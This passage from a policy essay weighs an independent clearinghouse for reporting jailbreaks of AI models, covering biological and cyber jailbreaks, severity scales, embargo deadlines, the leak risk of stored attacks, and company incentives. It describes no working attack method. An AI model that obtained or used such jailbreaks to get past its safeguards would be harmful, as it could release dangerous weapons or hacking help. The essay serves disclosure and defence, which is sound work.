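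In the longer term, the authors want an independent clearinghouse. The researcher with the biological jailbreak would then send one report instead of four. The clearinghouse would check who the reporter was, test the jailbreak against a common severity scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the flaw. Afterwards the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay them a bounty funded by the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks it received and how long fixes took.

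The idea has a close precedent in CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. An earlier version for AI has also been proposed. Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that researchers were discussing piloting a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with possible partners.

Cost is a serious difficulty, but probably not a decisive one. The clearinghouse would need biologists and security specialists to check submissions, secure computers to hold them, and staff to answer researchers. AI Frontiers does not estimate the total. Still, leading developers already pay for their own bounties and reviewers, and sharing some of this work could avoid having four teams check the same jailbreak. Keeping the clearinghouse independent of the companies that fund it is harder, though publishing its scores and the number of appeals would help.

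Poor reports could overwhelm a clearinghouse. Anyone can use a chatbot to write a convincing account of a flaw that does not exist, and Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical or false reports written by AI. A clearinghouse could require a working demonstration and use a form like FLARE-AI's to sort reports early. It could also check reporters' identities, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, but this would make anonymous reporting harder and might deter a doctor or teenager who notices a flaw by chance. A light identity check for ordinary reports and a stricter one for weapons-related jailbreaks would be a better compromise.

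The most serious objection is that the clearinghouse could spread working attacks. A collection of jailbreaks for the leading models would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments, and a jailbreak could leak from any company that received it. Cathedral's route into Anthropic's internal messages shows that even a leading AI company can expose sensitive discussions through ordinary business software. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by sending the full method only to companies whose models it had found to be vulnerable, and a general warning to the rest.

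A publication deadline also works better when the company can finish a fix in time. Google argues that problems with model content need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both may be right about different cases. If a company could not fix a dangerous jailbreak by the deadline, the clearinghouse could keep the jailbreak method under embargo for longer but disclose that the model had an unresolved problem.

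A clearinghouse would not end disagreement over what counts as a flaw. In the Fable 5 case, the administration thought it had evidence of a dangerous jailbreak, while Moussouris thought the model was doing useful defensive work. A clearinghouse could still reproduce the behaviour and publish its reasons for a score. It would help less with the biased CV ratings, because the proposal is for jailbreaks. FLARE-AI accepts reports of bias, but each company still has to decide what to do with them.

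CNAS proposes instead that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and decide what the public could safely learn. Government specialists could handle secret information and would be harder for companies to ignore. But some researchers, particularly abroad, might not want to report to an intelligence agency, and in the Fable 5 case the government was a party to the dispute.

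### Wording, incentives or technical difficulty

Companies could keep their promises without a common system because the pledges were vaguely worded. None of the three texts requires a shared form, a severity scale or a reply. But the wording did not prevent companies from agreeing on these things, and several helped design FLARE-AI though no pledge required it. Even the OECD's revised questionnaire has no question about whether companies use a common form for model flaws, so governments have added little pressure since.

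Technical difficulty explains more about why there is still no common way to report a flaw. A severity scale for bias would have to compare many small harms to different people, and nobody can fix a model's general tendencies as simply as a bug in a website. Piao and colleagues found that companies that mention AI flaws in their policies favour reports that look like ordinary security vulnerabilities, and these problems help to explain why. They do not explain why a company can acknowledge a security report within three days but sets no deadline for acknowledging a jailbreak report. It is not hard to provide an address for reports, a receipt and a common list of basic facts to include.

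Weak incentives best explain why these simpler parts are still missing. A company usually faces no penalty for leaving a jailbreak report unanswered, but confirming one may attract bad publicity. After the government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a cyber jailbreak programme without an NDA and published a draft severity scale within weeks, but it did not open an equivalent programme for biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

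Another possible reason for that difference is that companies can patch the software a hacking method targets, whereas instructions for a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades. Anthropic therefore has better grounds for secrecy in biology, but a company can keep a method secret and still publish a contact address and a deadline for replying. Akrites also suggests that companies will pay for shared systems when they depend on the result, since all its members use open-source software and suffer when it has bugs. Companies don't have the same reason to act on a jailbreak in a competitor's model.
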